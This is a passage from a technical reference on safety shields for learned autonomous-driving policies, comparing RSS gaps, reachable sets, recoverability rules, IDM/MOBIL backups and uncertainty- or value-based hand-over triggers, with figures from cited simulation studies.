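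Take an ego vehicle at 30 m/s and a leader at 20 m/s, with a 1-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². If the leader holds its speed, the ego vehicle needs 10 metres for the delay and 10²/12 = 8.3 metres for braking, about 18 metres in all. If the leader brakes equally hard, the ego vehicle needs 30 + 75 = 105 metres to stop, the leader needs 33, and the gap has to be about 72 metres. Other assumptions move the figure further:

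| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Leader holds its speed | 18 m |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², ego responds after 0.5 s | 57 m |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², ego responds after 1 s | 72 m |
| As above, but ego accelerates at 3 m/s² until it responds | 89 m |
| As above, and leader brakes at 8 m/s² | 97 m |

The choice of assumption can decide whether the shield acts at all. If a policy drives at 30 m/s, meets a truck doing 20 m/s every 2 kilometres, and starts to overtake when it is 45 metres behind, a shield with the 18-metre trigger never acts, while one with the 72-metre trigger acts at every truck, or 0.5 times per kilometre. In steady following, with the policy 25 metres behind a car and both travelling at 30 m/s, the required gap is zero under the first assumption and 30 metres under the second, so the trigger condition never holds under the first and always holds under the second.

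Neither assumption is absurd. Leaders rarely brake as hard as they can, but a shield exists partly for the occasions when they do.

### The Asmeta enforcer

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, used the RSS distance as the trigger for the same ABZ 2025 problem. They wrote the shield's rules in Asmeta, a formal modelling framework, and checked them with a model checker before use. The basic rule commands "slower" whenever the gap to the leader is at or below the RSS distance. A second version also commands "faster" when the gap is well above that distance. A third, for three-lane roads, also moves the car right whenever the right lane is free. The most cautious version always requires the gap that a car at top speed would need behind a stationary one, regardless of how the two cars are moving.

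The team tested two kinds of learned agent, a base agent penalised for collisions and an adversarial agent rewarded for them. Each run lasted 100 simulated seconds or until a crash. Without the enforcer, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with 1 of 800 with it. The adversarial agent crashed in all 200 of its unshielded runs, so the base agent's results are more informative about an ordinary policy. On three lanes, the base agent crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the enforcer and in none of 100 with it. On one lane, it never crashed.

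The single shielded crash happened because the software could observe only the four closest vehicles ahead. With three lanes of traffic, these did not always include the leader in the ego vehicle's lane, and at one decision per second the enforcer reacted too late. At two decisions per second there were no crashes, including in 50 extra runs.

The base agent's results on one lane show what each trigger did to the driving. The intervention figures are shares of all decisions.

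| Trigger | Distance, 1 decision/s | Interventions | Distance, 2 decisions/s | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.97 km | none | 0.99 km | none |
| RSS distance | 0.89 km | 21.1% | 0.98 km | 15.5% |
| RSS distance, plus "faster" | 1.44 km | 40.3% | 1.45 km | 32.5% |
| Top-speed worst case | 0.08 km | 14.7% | 0.06 km | 14.6% |

This design uses the time between decisions as the response time in the RSS formula, so deciding more often shortens the required gap. When the shield with the plain RSS trigger decided twice as often, interventions fell by about a quarter and the loss of distance fell from 8 to 1 per cent.

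The most cautious trigger had the lowest intervention rate and almost stopped the car. Its required gap does not shrink as the car slows down, so it kept braking until the leader was out of sight. The enforcer then had nothing to react to, and Bombarda and colleagues observed that the agent slowed to a halt on its own. The "faster" version shows the opposite pattern, since many of its interventions were unrelated to danger. An intervention rate should therefore be interpreted alongside the distance driven and the kind of action the shield took.

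### Reachable sets

RSS accounts for only one possible action by one leading vehicle. A reachable set, by contrast, contains every position another vehicle could occupy at a given moment, within stated limits on its braking, acceleration and steering. A proposed action passes only if the ego vehicle's planned path avoids the reachable sets of all surrounding vehicles at every moment.

These sets grow quickly. If a neighbouring car can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², its position is uncertain by 4 metres either way after 1 second, 16 after 2 seconds and 36 after 3. For a single leader in the same lane, the worst case is still full braking, so the test is roughly equivalent to RSS. The extra caution comes from vehicles in other lanes, which might speed up, slow down or change lanes.

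Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) applied this test to highway driving in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. Their agent could change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. For each option, the shield planned a path of up to 2.7 seconds, added a full-braking stop to the end, and checked the result against the reachable sets. These sets accounted for physical limits and traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards. The shield removed unsafe options before the agent chose. If none was left, a cruise controller proven safe kept the car in its lane.

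The team replaced one car at a time in recordings of German highways and gave the agent that car's final position as its goal. Shielded agents caused no collisions, while agents trained and tested without the shield caused them in 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of test scenarios. But the shielded agents reached the goal in only 75 to 88 per cent of scenarios, compared with 95 to 97 per cent for the unshielded agents. Average speeds were almost identical, so comparing speed alone would not have revealed this drawback. The collision figures cover only crashes the ego vehicle caused. They exclude cases in which another car hit it from behind, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react.

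They also tested agents with the shield added or removed after training. Agents trained without the shield but tested with it caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 per cent of scenarios, matching the best agent trained with it. This is encouraging for anyone adding a shield to a finished policy. Agents trained with the shield but tested without it crashed in 23 to 27 per cent of scenarios, because they had never experienced the dangerous situations it kept them out of.

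If the limits used to compute a reachable set are too narrow, a real car can leave the set, but limits that are too wide leave little free road in dense traffic, where Krasowski and colleagues found that their agent drove more cautiously than people do. Safe following distances also depend on the braking assumed for the ego vehicle. The team assumed 11.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, which gives 31 metres in the example above instead of 72. The human drivers in the recordings sometimes kept an even shorter distance.

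### Simulated futures

A shield can also simulate many possible futures and act on their average risk. Unlike a worst-case test, this method can give likely events more weight than unlikely ones. But it isn't necessarily more cautious than a reachable set, because a rare disaster may barely raise the average, and the futures include only what the simulator's drivers can do.

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, tried this in highway-env with a monitor they called a gatekeeper. (It shares only its name with the method in the five-lane test by Kim and colleagues.) Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulated 128 futures, each ten steps long, and added up the predicted losses:

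- risk = sum over future steps of discount^step × average loss at that step

The loss rises when a car collides, drives far from its target speed, or closes in on a neighbour. The term for closing in grows with the square of the closing speed and falls with distance, so it behaves roughly like the deceleration a driver would need to avoid contact. It halves with each lane between the two cars. Each gatekeeper averages its risk with those of nearby gatekeepers before deciding.

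Both drivers in the study used IDM and MOBIL. The normal driver, "Hotshot", followed closely and changed lanes aggressively, while the backup, "Defensive", kept more distance. Neither was learned, so the study tests the trigger and the switching but not how a neural network would behave with them.

Each simulation had 24 cars, of which 12 were background traffic and 12 started as Hotshot drivers. Walters and colleagues gave gatekeepers to either 4 or all 12 of the Hotshot cars and ran 1,200 simulations of 80 steps for each arrangement. With 4 gatekeepers, crashes fell slightly compared with all-Hotshot driving. With 12, the crash record was close to that of all-Defensive driving for the first half of the run and then got worse. During the first half, speed stayed near the Hotshot level, and for a time the total loss was lower than with either fixed style. For most of the run, between 10 and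 40 per cent of the cars were in Defensive mode.

Some crashes happened even when all 12 cars drove defensively throughout, and a trigger cannot make the cars safer than their backup. This trigger's simulations also started from complete knowledge of the traffic, which a real car would not have.

### The recoverability rule

The gap tests above measure how dangerous a situation is, but not whether a particular backup can handle it. Model predictive shielding checks this directly. It expresses the simulation test from the start of this reference as a rule about states. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the car from that state to a safe stop without a collision. The policy may act only if its action leads to a recoverable state.

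The argument for safety works one step at a time. Suppose the car is in a recoverable state, which by definition is one from which the backup can reach a safe stop. If the policy's action would lead to another recoverable state, the shield allows it. If not, the backup acts instead. The car therefore never leaves the recoverable states, whatever action the policy chooses, provided that it started in one and the predictions are right.

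The 72-metre recoverable limit assumes a backup that needs 1 second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², behind a leader that also brakes at 6 m/s². A shield may respond much faster than a person. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, including the time for the brakes to take effect, the limit falls to about 45 metres. A shield that assumes a human reaction time therefore triggers earlier than the rule requires, but the extra distance helps allow for prediction errors.

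Looking only one step ahead does not work. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains why, using a common type of filter that limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. If the filter lets the gap to a stationary car shrink by 20 per cent in each 0.1-second step, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 3 metres per step and does not have to brake until the gap is down to 15 metres. Stopping from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres. The filter therefore allows the car to continue at full speed until no possible action can keep it within the limit.

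Their experiments support this. They tested different filters on policies that collided 1.39 times per kilometre in a simulated roundabout and intersection. With the five filters that predicted one step ahead, the policies still collided between 0.25 and 1.22 times per kilometre. There were no collisions with the filters that simulated braking to a standstill.

The rule also needs an assumption about other drivers, since a car that stops safely can still be hit. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) assumed only that people take some reasonable evasive action when they have to. In their tests, this meant braking at least half as hard as the robot car while steering up to 18 degrees to either side. The shield checked every combination of braking and steering within those limits. The controller it supervised was a simple one that headed for its goal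 without accounting for anyone else.

With simulated drivers, the shielded car was always safe in merging, crossing and turning tasks, and only slightly slower than without the shield. When 18 people steered the other car by keyboard, some runs were unsafe. The team had tuned the limits as aggressively as the simulated drivers allowed, and the human drivers sometimes exceeded them.

### Full braking beneath IDM

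A recoverability check is valid only for the backup it simulates. If the check assumes full braking but IDM takes over, the guarantee no longer applies, because IDM may brake less. In the earlier example, the leader was 15 metres ahead and braked at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, and IDM, limited to 6 m/s², hit it. An emergency brake that also achieves 8 m/s² would stop in the same distance as the leader. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car would travel 3 metres before braking, and the two cars would stop 12 metres apart.

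A second weakness of IDM as the final backup is that it is a following rule and does not normally end in a stop, so a separate argument is needed to show that following will remain safe. Full braking ends after a known time, so the check can cover the whole manoeuvre. For example, a car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s stops after 5 seconds.

IDM can still do most of the work if full braking sits beneath it. One arrangement uses an early trigger for IDM and the recoverability rule for the emergency brake:

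- the policy drives while the gap is comfortable
- IDM drives once the early trigger has fired
- full braking replaces either of them if their next action would lead to a state from which full braking could no longer avoid a crash

In the example with a leader at 20 m/s, the early trigger could be set at a gap of 72 metres and the emergency limit at 45 metres. With the settings from the first worked example, IDM would start by braking at 4.2 m/s², and the gap could shrink by 27 metres before the emergency brake was needed. Because the safety argument depends only on full braking, IDM does not have to be proven safe, and its settings can be chosen to give the best ride.

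Going straight from the policy to full braking is simpler but rougher. Xu and colleagues compared model predictive shielding, with full braking as its backup, with their own filter, which searches for the acceptable action closest to the policy's. Model predictive shielding fell back to full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, and their filter did so 3.3 times. Neither had a collision, and about the same number of cars got through per second. The lower figure counts only complete fallbacks, and on the same policies the new filter also changed 13.7 per cent of actions by a smaller amount. Both results assume that every car is connected, announces its route and cooperates, which is far from the case on a highway where one shielded car drives among people.

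Full braking on a highway is also dangerous, especially for the driver behind. Inala and colleagues therefore tested a backup that pulls over towards the shoulder before stopping. It was always safe with simulated drivers merging from a ramp. For an unprotected left turn, they built another backup that drives clear of the intersection before stopping. It took slightly longer than one that stopped immediately, but it never blocked the intersection. They did not compare stopping with pulling over on the same highway task, so we cannot tell from their tests which is safer.

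Sometimes a car has to speed up to avoid a collision. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) replayed a recorded scene in which a car approached a red light while another vehicle moved into its path from the side. The original driving policy kept slowing down and collided. Their corrected policy accelerated slightly, to 8.2 m/s, and passed with about half a metre to spare. Neither IDM nor an emergency brake would have produced that manoeuvre. A shield with a braking backup will therefore treat some states as unrecoverable even though a more capable backup could escape them.

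### Taking over during a lane change

A takeover in the middle of a lane change is awkward because the car is in two lanes at once. The ABZ enforcer avoids the problem by switching off until the lane change is complete. Krasowski and colleagues also required the car to finish any lane change it had begun, but their shield had checked the whole manoeuvre beforehand. Requiring the car to finish is hard to justify without such a check. The Asmeta enforcer treats the right lane as free if it would detect no vehicle ahead there, so a fast car approaching from behind does not prevent the move. MOBIL's safety test would at least account for that car.

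A shield that checks only short actions has to decide at takeover whether to finish a lane change or go back. It can simulate both, each followed by braking, and choose one that stays safe. Suppose the car is halfway into the left lane at 25 m/s and a follower there is travelling at 35 m/s. If the follower is 40 metres behind and takes 1 second to react, the gap shrinks to 30 metres before it brakes, and it needs to brake at 1.7 m/s². Finishing is reasonable if the lane ahead is clear. If the follower is 15 metres behind, as in the opening highway scene, it needs to brake at 10 m/s², and the car should return to its old lane if that lane is still free.

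Until the car is fully inside one lane, IDM should compute an acceleration for the leader in each lane it occupies and use the lower value. Otherwise the car may accelerate towards the empty lane while part of it is still behind a truck. The new target lane also has to stay fixed for a while, or the car may weave between two lanes that look almost equally good.

### Returning control to the policy

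Using the same threshold for takeover and hand-back can cause the rapid switching described earlier. Suppose the shield makes ten decisions a second and uses the 72-metre RSS trigger, recalculated as the ego vehicle's speed changes, and the policy accelerates at 3 m/s² whenever it has control. When the gap falls just below the required distance, IDM takes over and brakes for 0.1 seconds. The car loses 0.4 m/s, which shortens the required gap by 2.5 metres, while the actual gap shrinks by only 1 metre. The actual gap now exceeds the required one, so the policy regains control, accelerates, and triggers the shield again one step later. This would produce five activations a second.

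Adding a second, stricter threshold for returning control to the policy lengthens each activation. If the gap must be 20 per cent above the RSS distance before the policy regains control, IDM drives for about 1.2 seconds and slows the car to 26 m/s. The policy then accelerates for half a second before the shield triggers again. This is a large improvement, but the car still speeds up and brakes about every two seconds.

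The backup must also be able to reach the stricter threshold. Behind a leader at 20 m/s, IDM with these settings settles at a gap of 34 metres, while the RSS distance at equal speeds is 20 metres. If the hand-back threshold were twice the RSS distance, or 40 metres, the policy would never get control back while the car followed that leader.

A minimum dwell time keeps the backup in control for a fixed period after each takeover. With a 3-second minimum, the shield can activate at most once every 3 seconds, regardless of what the policy does. This makes the car slower; in the example, it slows to about 24 m/s before the policy regains control. The minimum should apply only to the backup, because a minimum for the policy would prevent the shield from acting during that period.

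Walters and colleagues switched to the Defensive driving style when the risk rose above 1.1 times the chosen limit, and back to the Hotshot style when it fell below 0.9 times the limit. They spread each switch over ten steps. A gradual change suits the return to normal driving, but a delay of several steps at takeover uses up distance that the backup may need.

All of these rules test whether the danger has passed, but the policy may still fail to cope with what comes next. Guan and Li train one network to estimate whether the original policy would stay safe if it drove on from the present state, and another to estimate whether a corrected policy could bring the car back to a state where it would. The correction starts when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It ends, and the original policy resumes, when the first estimate rises above 0.9. The correction is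 learned rather than rule-based, but a shield with IDM as its backup could use the same hand-back test.

In simulations of recorded city traffic, the original policy collided or left the road in 244 of 1,708 scenarios. The corrections repaired 117 of these but caused failures in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that had been safe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43 per cent, to 140. Corrections were active 1.2 per cent of the time in the originally safe scenarios and 39 per cent of the time in the unsafe ones. In theory, the method guarantees safety when both estimates are exact, but trained networks only approximate them, and more than half of the original failures remained.

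In the red-light scene, the correction switched on three times in just over four seconds, even with thresholds as far apart as 0.3 and 0.9. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two activations, the car crashed. Removing the third reduced the smallest clearance from 53 to 45 centimetres. The other vehicle had stopped and then started again, so returning control to the policy looked justified at one moment but was wrong just over a second later.

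Their condition for starting a correction also leaves the original policy in control when recovery seems impossible. An emergency brake should still act then, because slowing down before an unavoidable crash makes it less severe.

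## Triggering on the policy's uncertainty or on a comparison with the backup

A danger trigger based on gaps and speeds fires at the same distance for every policy, whether that policy has handled many similar scenes or none. A shield can also use information about the policy itself. It can measure how closely the current scene resembles the policy's training data and hand over to the backup when the resemblance is poor, or it can estimate how well the policy and the backup would each do from the current state and give control to the better one.

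Both methods usually rely on value estimates. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it and then driving on, with later rewards counting slightly less. Many policies estimate the value of every available action and take the one with the highest estimate. A single network produces these estimates for any input, including scenes unlike anything in its training, and there is no way to tell from the estimates alone whether they are reliable.

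### Ten networks that disagree

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten networks on the same task and used disagreement among them as the warning. The task was to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer along a three-lane highway in SUMO, at up to 25 m/s, among cars with desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s. Once a second, the agent chose whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, and whether to keep its lane or change to either side. It could also brake at 4 m/s².

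Networks trained on similar data may agree by accident where they have no data. To prevent this, each of the ten estimates had two parts:

- value estimate = trained network + 50 × fixed random network

The fixed network (the "prior") has random weights that never change. Where data are plentiful, training adjusts the other part until the sum of the two is right, which cancels the random contribution. That contribution remains where there are no data, so the ten estimates still differ there. Each new experience also had a 50% chance of entering each network's training memory, so no two networks learned from quite the same driving.

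Hoel and colleagues measure disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In ordinary test traffic it settled at around 0.01 for the chosen action, so they set the limit at 0.02. The trained agent takes the action with the highest mean value among those below the limit. If every action is above the limit, the truck keeps its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

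A truck near its top speed earns almost 1 point a second, and with the discount used, values can reach about 100. At that value, a coefficient of 0.02 means a spread of 2 points, or about two seconds of good driving. Because the coefficient depends on the reward, a builder cannot copy the 0.02 to another policy. For example, a bonus for every second on the road would lower the coefficient by raising the mean without changing the disagreement.

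One test placed a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead of the truck, which was travelling at 25 m/s with slower traffic blocking the next lane. The training traffic had never included a stopped vehicle. An ordinary agent with a single network braked too late and hit it. Holding speed also had the highest average value across the ten networks, and would have caused a crash. But when the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the networks' disagreement rose above the limit, and the fallback braked early enough to avoid a collision, since stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 78 metres.

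In another test, a slow vehicle blocked the truck while a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the left lane. The single-network agent moved left and caused a collision. The ten networks also gave a lane change the highest value, but its coefficient was above 0.025. The coefficient for staying in the lane and braking gently was about 0.015, so the truck did this until the fast car had passed, then changed lanes. The limit had excluded the unfamiliar actions without a full handover to the backup. In scenes with an oncoming vehicle, which is even more unusual on a one-way road, the coefficient was above 0.2.

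These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not give a rate of prevented crashes. Hoel and colleagues switched the limit off during their ordinary test episodes, so they also did not measure how often it would fire in familiar traffic. A danger trigger could also have caught both cases. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², the RSS distance behind the stopped vehicle is 103 metres, about half the sensor range. With the same values, a check on the fast follower would reject any lane change with less than about 142 metres behind the truck. An uncertainty trigger should be more useful in scenes where nobody has written a distance rule. Hoel and colleagues expected a real vehicle to need a separate safety layer underneath, and suggested that their method could reduce how often that layer acts.

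IDM could replace their fixed braking command. With the settings from the first worked example, it would brake at about 1 m/s² when the stopped vehicle came into view and harder later, which is easier on the driver behind.

### Giving the policy control only where it should do better

Even in a situation unfamiliar to the learned policy, the backup may drive no better. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes CARL, which compares the two drivers and uses the rule-based one by default. The learned policy intervenes only when the rule-based driver seems to be in difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. The aim was to make a policy of some use before its training was complete.

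Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out a closely related calculation in full. Ten networks, each trained on a different random selection of the data, estimate the value of the learned policy's action and of the rule-based driver's action. The learned policy drives only if all of these hold:

- the average value of its action is at least that of the rule-based action
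- more than a set share of the ten networks rank its action higher
- training has covered both actions in similar scenes at least a set number of times

The training count guards against ten networks agreeing by luck. The system computes it by dividing the range of each input into tenths and counting how often that combination of scene and action appeared in training.

The test was a left turn across traffic at a junction without lights, in the CARLA driving simulator. Zhou and colleagues saved the networks at many stages of training and gave each version 1,000 attempts. The combined driver's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent, and it beat the rule-based driver at every stage. The learned policy alone needed about 120,000 training steps to catch up with the rule-based driver.

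In one recorded turn, the learned policy was driving while the variance of the ten estimates was 0.007. After 0.2 seconds the variance was 0.028 and the training count was zero, so the rule-based driver took over and braked almost to a standstill. The learned policy was back in control 0.6 seconds into the sequence and completed the turn. The safe outcome depended on the rule-based driver having room to brake, which neither the variance nor the count measures.

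### Which rule-based driver did they use?

These results apply directly to an IDM and MOBIL backup only if the rule-based driver was built from those models. In the left-turn study, Zhou and colleagues instead used a lattice planner, which generates seven candidate paths, discards those that would hit another vehicle at its predicted position, and picks the best of the rest. If no path is left, it brakes. They write that any existing rule-based driver could replace the planner, but they did not test another.

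The evidence that CARL uses IDM and MOBIL is second-hand. Its 2021 abstract mentions only a rule-based driving policy. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) cites the CARL paper and a 2022 successor from the same group as precedents for generating actions with IDM and MOBIL.

Dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning (DCARL) is the version that reached a real car. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares it with "the default self-driving policy", as the abstract calls it without mentioning IDM or MOBIL. Cao, Jiang and colleagues report that further training always maintained or improved performance, and that the combined driver matched or beat the default at every stage. They tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated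 at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can run on a real car, but weak evidence about crash rates, which need far more driving to measure. It also cannot be counted as a road test of IDM and MOBIL.

### A learned safeguard for a rule-based driver

The same comparison can work with the roles reversed. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) put a rule-based driver in control and gave the job of rescuing it to a planner based on reinforcement learning. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising actions. The activation function is

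- C = value of the best alternative − value of letting the driver continue − threshold

The safeguard takes over when C is above zero. Each 0.75-second step without a crash earns 5 points, and the search looks 12 steps, or 9 seconds, ahead. With a discount of 0.95 per step, surviving the whole period is worth about 46 points. The threshold is 1 point, so if a perfectly safe alternative exists, the safeguard takes over when continuing has more than a 2 per cent chance of an immediate crash. For a crash halfway through the period, which loses fewer points, the limit is about 5 per cent.

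The search assumes that the surrounding cars drive by IDM and MOBIL, and estimates each car's settings from its recent movements. It evaluates the driver's own actions first and explores others if those look risky. The safeguard can act only when the following gap is shorter than the RSS distance, so the comparison can cancel an intervention that RSS would have made but cannot start one at a longer gap.

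Cao and colleagues compared it with a safeguard based on reachable sets. Both safeguards could brake and change lanes. One of the two supervised drivers used the Gipps model, an older car-following rule, and stayed in its lane. The other used IDM and MOBIL. They simulated 15,000 runs of 30 seconds for each combination.

| Supervised driver | Safeguard | Interventions per 1,000 km | Collisions | Collisions per 1,000 km | Average speed |
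|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Reachable set | 96.3 | 66 | 9.2 (printed as 8.2) | 56.2 km/h |
| Gipps | Adaptive | 51.0 | 43 | 6.0 | 59.3 km/h |
| IDM and MOBIL | Reachable set | 167.7 | 106 | 14.4 | 57.5 km/h |
| IDM and MOBIL | Adaptive | 80.5 | 78 | 10.6 | 60.6 km/h |

For the Gipps driver, the paper reports a 34.8 per cent fall in collisions, but its printed rates of 8.2 and 6.0 per 1,000 kilometres give a fall of only 27 per cent. The percentage is correct, since collisions fell from 66 to 43. The printed 8.2 appears to be a mistake, because 66 collisions in 7,194 kilometres is 9.2 per 1,000 kilometres.

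The adaptive safeguard gained speed by changing lanes where the reachable-set safeguard braked. With the Gipps driver, it made about 340 lane changes and braked hard 28 times, while the reachable-set safeguard made about 6 lane changes and braked hard 687 times. The reachable-set safeguard's worst-case assumptions had ruled out many lane changes that would have helped. When the adaptive safeguard and a plain RSS safeguard could only brake, they had 54 and 61 collisions respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

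Every run used a safeguard, so the table shows that the car drove faster with one safeguard than with another, but not how much either slowed it compared with no safeguard. The planner also had an advantage that it would lose on a real road, because the test traffic actually followed IDM and MOBIL, with added noise. The traffic was deliberately extreme, with time gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. After adjusting the Gipps results to ordinary traffic, Cao and colleagues estimated 4.1 collisions per million kilometres with the reachable-set safeguard and 2.4 with theirs.

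The last two rows are also relevant to using IDM and MOBIL as a backup. In this aggressive traffic, the pair needed more rescuing than the Gipps driver and still crashed more often. The order reversed after the adjustment to ordinary traffic, where the pair's estimated rates were 2.2 and 1.4 per million kilometres. Cao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the pair's choice of emptier lanes.

### The argument for a performance floor

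Comparing values guarantees that the combined driver does at least as well as the backup on average, under the strong assumption that the shield knows the exact value of each action when the backup drives from then on. The shield accepts the policy's action only if it is worth at least as much as the backup's, so taking that action once and then returning to the backup cannot lower the expected total reward. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

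Huang and colleagues make a version of this argument for a training method, physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF), in which the "physics" is IDM and MOBIL. A person watches the learned policy drive in a simulator and takes over when it does badly. A group of networks then estimates the value of the person's action and the value of the action from IDM and MOBIL. The car carries out the person's action if its estimated value is at least 0.5 higher, and the rule-based action otherwise. The policy learns from the result.

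After training, the learned policy drives without the person or the rule-based model, so PE-RLHF is not a runtime shield, although it contains the same comparison. Huang and colleagues claim that the finished policy will do at least as well as IDM and MOBIL even if the person's driving gets worse.

Their proof does not establish that, because it concerns an idealised driver that chooses the better of the two actions at every step and places no limit on how far the learned policy may fall short of that driver. The proof also uses exact values, whereas the method estimates them with trained networks. Those networks learn the value of taking an action and then driving as an expert would, not as IDM and MOBIL would. An action can therefore score well because an expert would recover from it, even if IDM and MOBIL would not.

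The experiments are more informative than the proof. Huang and colleagues tested the finished policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates varied roads and obstacles. Safety violations are collisions with vehicles or objects. The "professional" mentors had at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator, and the amateurs had less than one hour. The last column gives the average number of violations divided by the average distance.

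| Driver in the test | Reached destination | Violations per episode | Distance per episode | Violations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL | 31% | 0.49 | 109 m | 4.5 |
| PE-RLHF, professional mentors | 85% | 0.47 | 177 m | 2.7 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur mentors | 83% | 0.77 | 176 m | 4.4 |

The learned policies reached the destination at rates far above the floor, but the policy trained by amateurs did much worse than the floor on violations per episode. Much of that gap arises because the policy drove further, since the rates per kilometre are almost equal. Each method was repeated only three times, so the small differences mean little. The rule-based model did help training, since violations per episode rose from 0.47 to 1.48 without it.

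Doing at least as well as IDM and MOBIL on average is also a modest guarantee for city driving. They are rules for moving traffic, so they often got stuck behind broken-down cars, traffic cones and roadblocks.

Even when the value estimates are perfect, a shield that sets a floor on value can still choose the less safe driver, because value combines safety with progress. In the left-turn study by Zhou and colleagues, a completed turn earned 1 point, and a collision or stopping for too long earned 0. Suppose the rule-based driver crashes in 2 of 100 turns and gets stuck in 30, and the learned policy crashes in 10 and gets stuck in 5. The learned policy has the higher value, 0.85 against 0.68, but crashes five times as often. A shield should compare estimated crash risk first and use progress only to choose between drivers whose risks are similar.

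### Where the estimates go wrong

Ten networks can agree and all be wrong. If they all trained in a simulator where every neighbour reacts instantly, they would all approve the unsafe lane change in the opening highway scene. Their disagreement would stay low because the positions and speeds are familiar and the follower's reaction time is not among their inputs. It would also stay low if the sensors missed a stationary car, because all ten networks would receive the description of an empty road, which is about the most familiar input there is. A distance trigger fed by the same sensors would also miss the stationary car, but it would catch the lane change if its designer had allowed for a one-second reaction time.

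The opposite error is to hand over in a scene that is new but harmless. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, training had never covered a scene at the end of a turn, and the variance of the ten estimates there was 0.017, compared with 0.005 in a well-covered scene. Yet the estimates were close to the true value, so handing over would have lost time for no benefit. Even rare false alarms can slow a vehicle noticeably. If 1 in 100 ordinary decisions exceeded the limit set by Hoel and colleagues, their truck would brake hard about once every 2.5 kilometres at full speed, and each one-second application would slow it by 4 m/s.

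Comparing two values is less reliable where data are scarce, because a large error can make the worse action look better. Suppose the policy's action is truly worth 2 points less than the backup's. If the estimates have typical errors of 3 points for the policy and 1 for the backup, the policy's action will look better in about 26 per cent of such scenes. With plenty of data and errors of half a point each, this falls to 0.2 per cent. Requiring the policy's estimate to be 3 points higher reduces the 26 per cent to about 6, but also rejects every real improvement smaller than 3 points.

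The shield can also keep training data on unfamiliar scenes scarce. If the backup drives through every such scene, the car records only what happens when the backup acts there, not what the policy's own choice would have led to. The scene therefore stays unfamiliar to the policy, and the shield keeps triggering. One way out is to simulate the recorded scene with the policy in control. Hoel and colleagues thought that finding scenes to add to training might be a more important use of their method than triggering a fallback.

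### Confidence that matches results

A confidence threshold is meaningful only if the confidence is calibrated. If a shield calculates 85 per cent confidence that the policy will do better than the backup, the policy should do better in about 85 of every 100 such scenes.

More recent work states its confidence as a probability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, switch between a policy trained on human interventions and a copy that has gone on learning from rewards. For each policy's action, a network predicts an average return and a spread σ. The confidence that the reward-trained policy is better is

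- confidence = Φ[(its average − the other's average)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The reward-trained policy drives only if the result is above 85 per cent. Suppose its average return is 50 and the other policy's is 48. With a spread of 1 for each, the confidence is 92 per cent and it drives. With a spread of 1.5 for each, the confidence is 83 per cent and the human-guided policy drives, although the averages have not changed.

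This made the second stage of training in MetaDrive less disruptive. When learning from rewards began, performance fell by 70 per cent without switching, by 50 per cent when the switch compared only averages, and by 20 per cent with the confidence formula. The finished system reached its destination in 91 per cent of tests, compared with 83 per cent for the human-guided policy, and its collision cost per episode was 0.16 instead of 0.31. Li and colleagues also trained a vehicle for about two hours on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a person ready to take over. It completed the training route, and they tried it on a second route among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. These drives were too short to estimate a crash rate, and neither of the system's two policies used IDM and MOBIL.

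The 85 per cent is not calibrated, because Li and colleagues did not compare their probabilities with how often the chosen policy did better. Also, σ describes how much returns vary, not how little data the network has seen, so a network can predict a narrow spread for a scene that was absent from its training. Disagreement between separately trained networks is a better sign of missing data.

Their proof of a performance floor has a related fault, which makes its formula wrong at the setting they used, δ = 0.15. The formula subtracts an allowance proportional to Φ⁻¹(δ) × σ_max, where σ_max is an upper limit on the spread. Because Φ⁻¹(0.15) is about −1.04, subtracting the allowance raises the floor, and a larger σ_max raises it further. Any larger number is also a valid upper limit, so the floor could be raised indefinitely.

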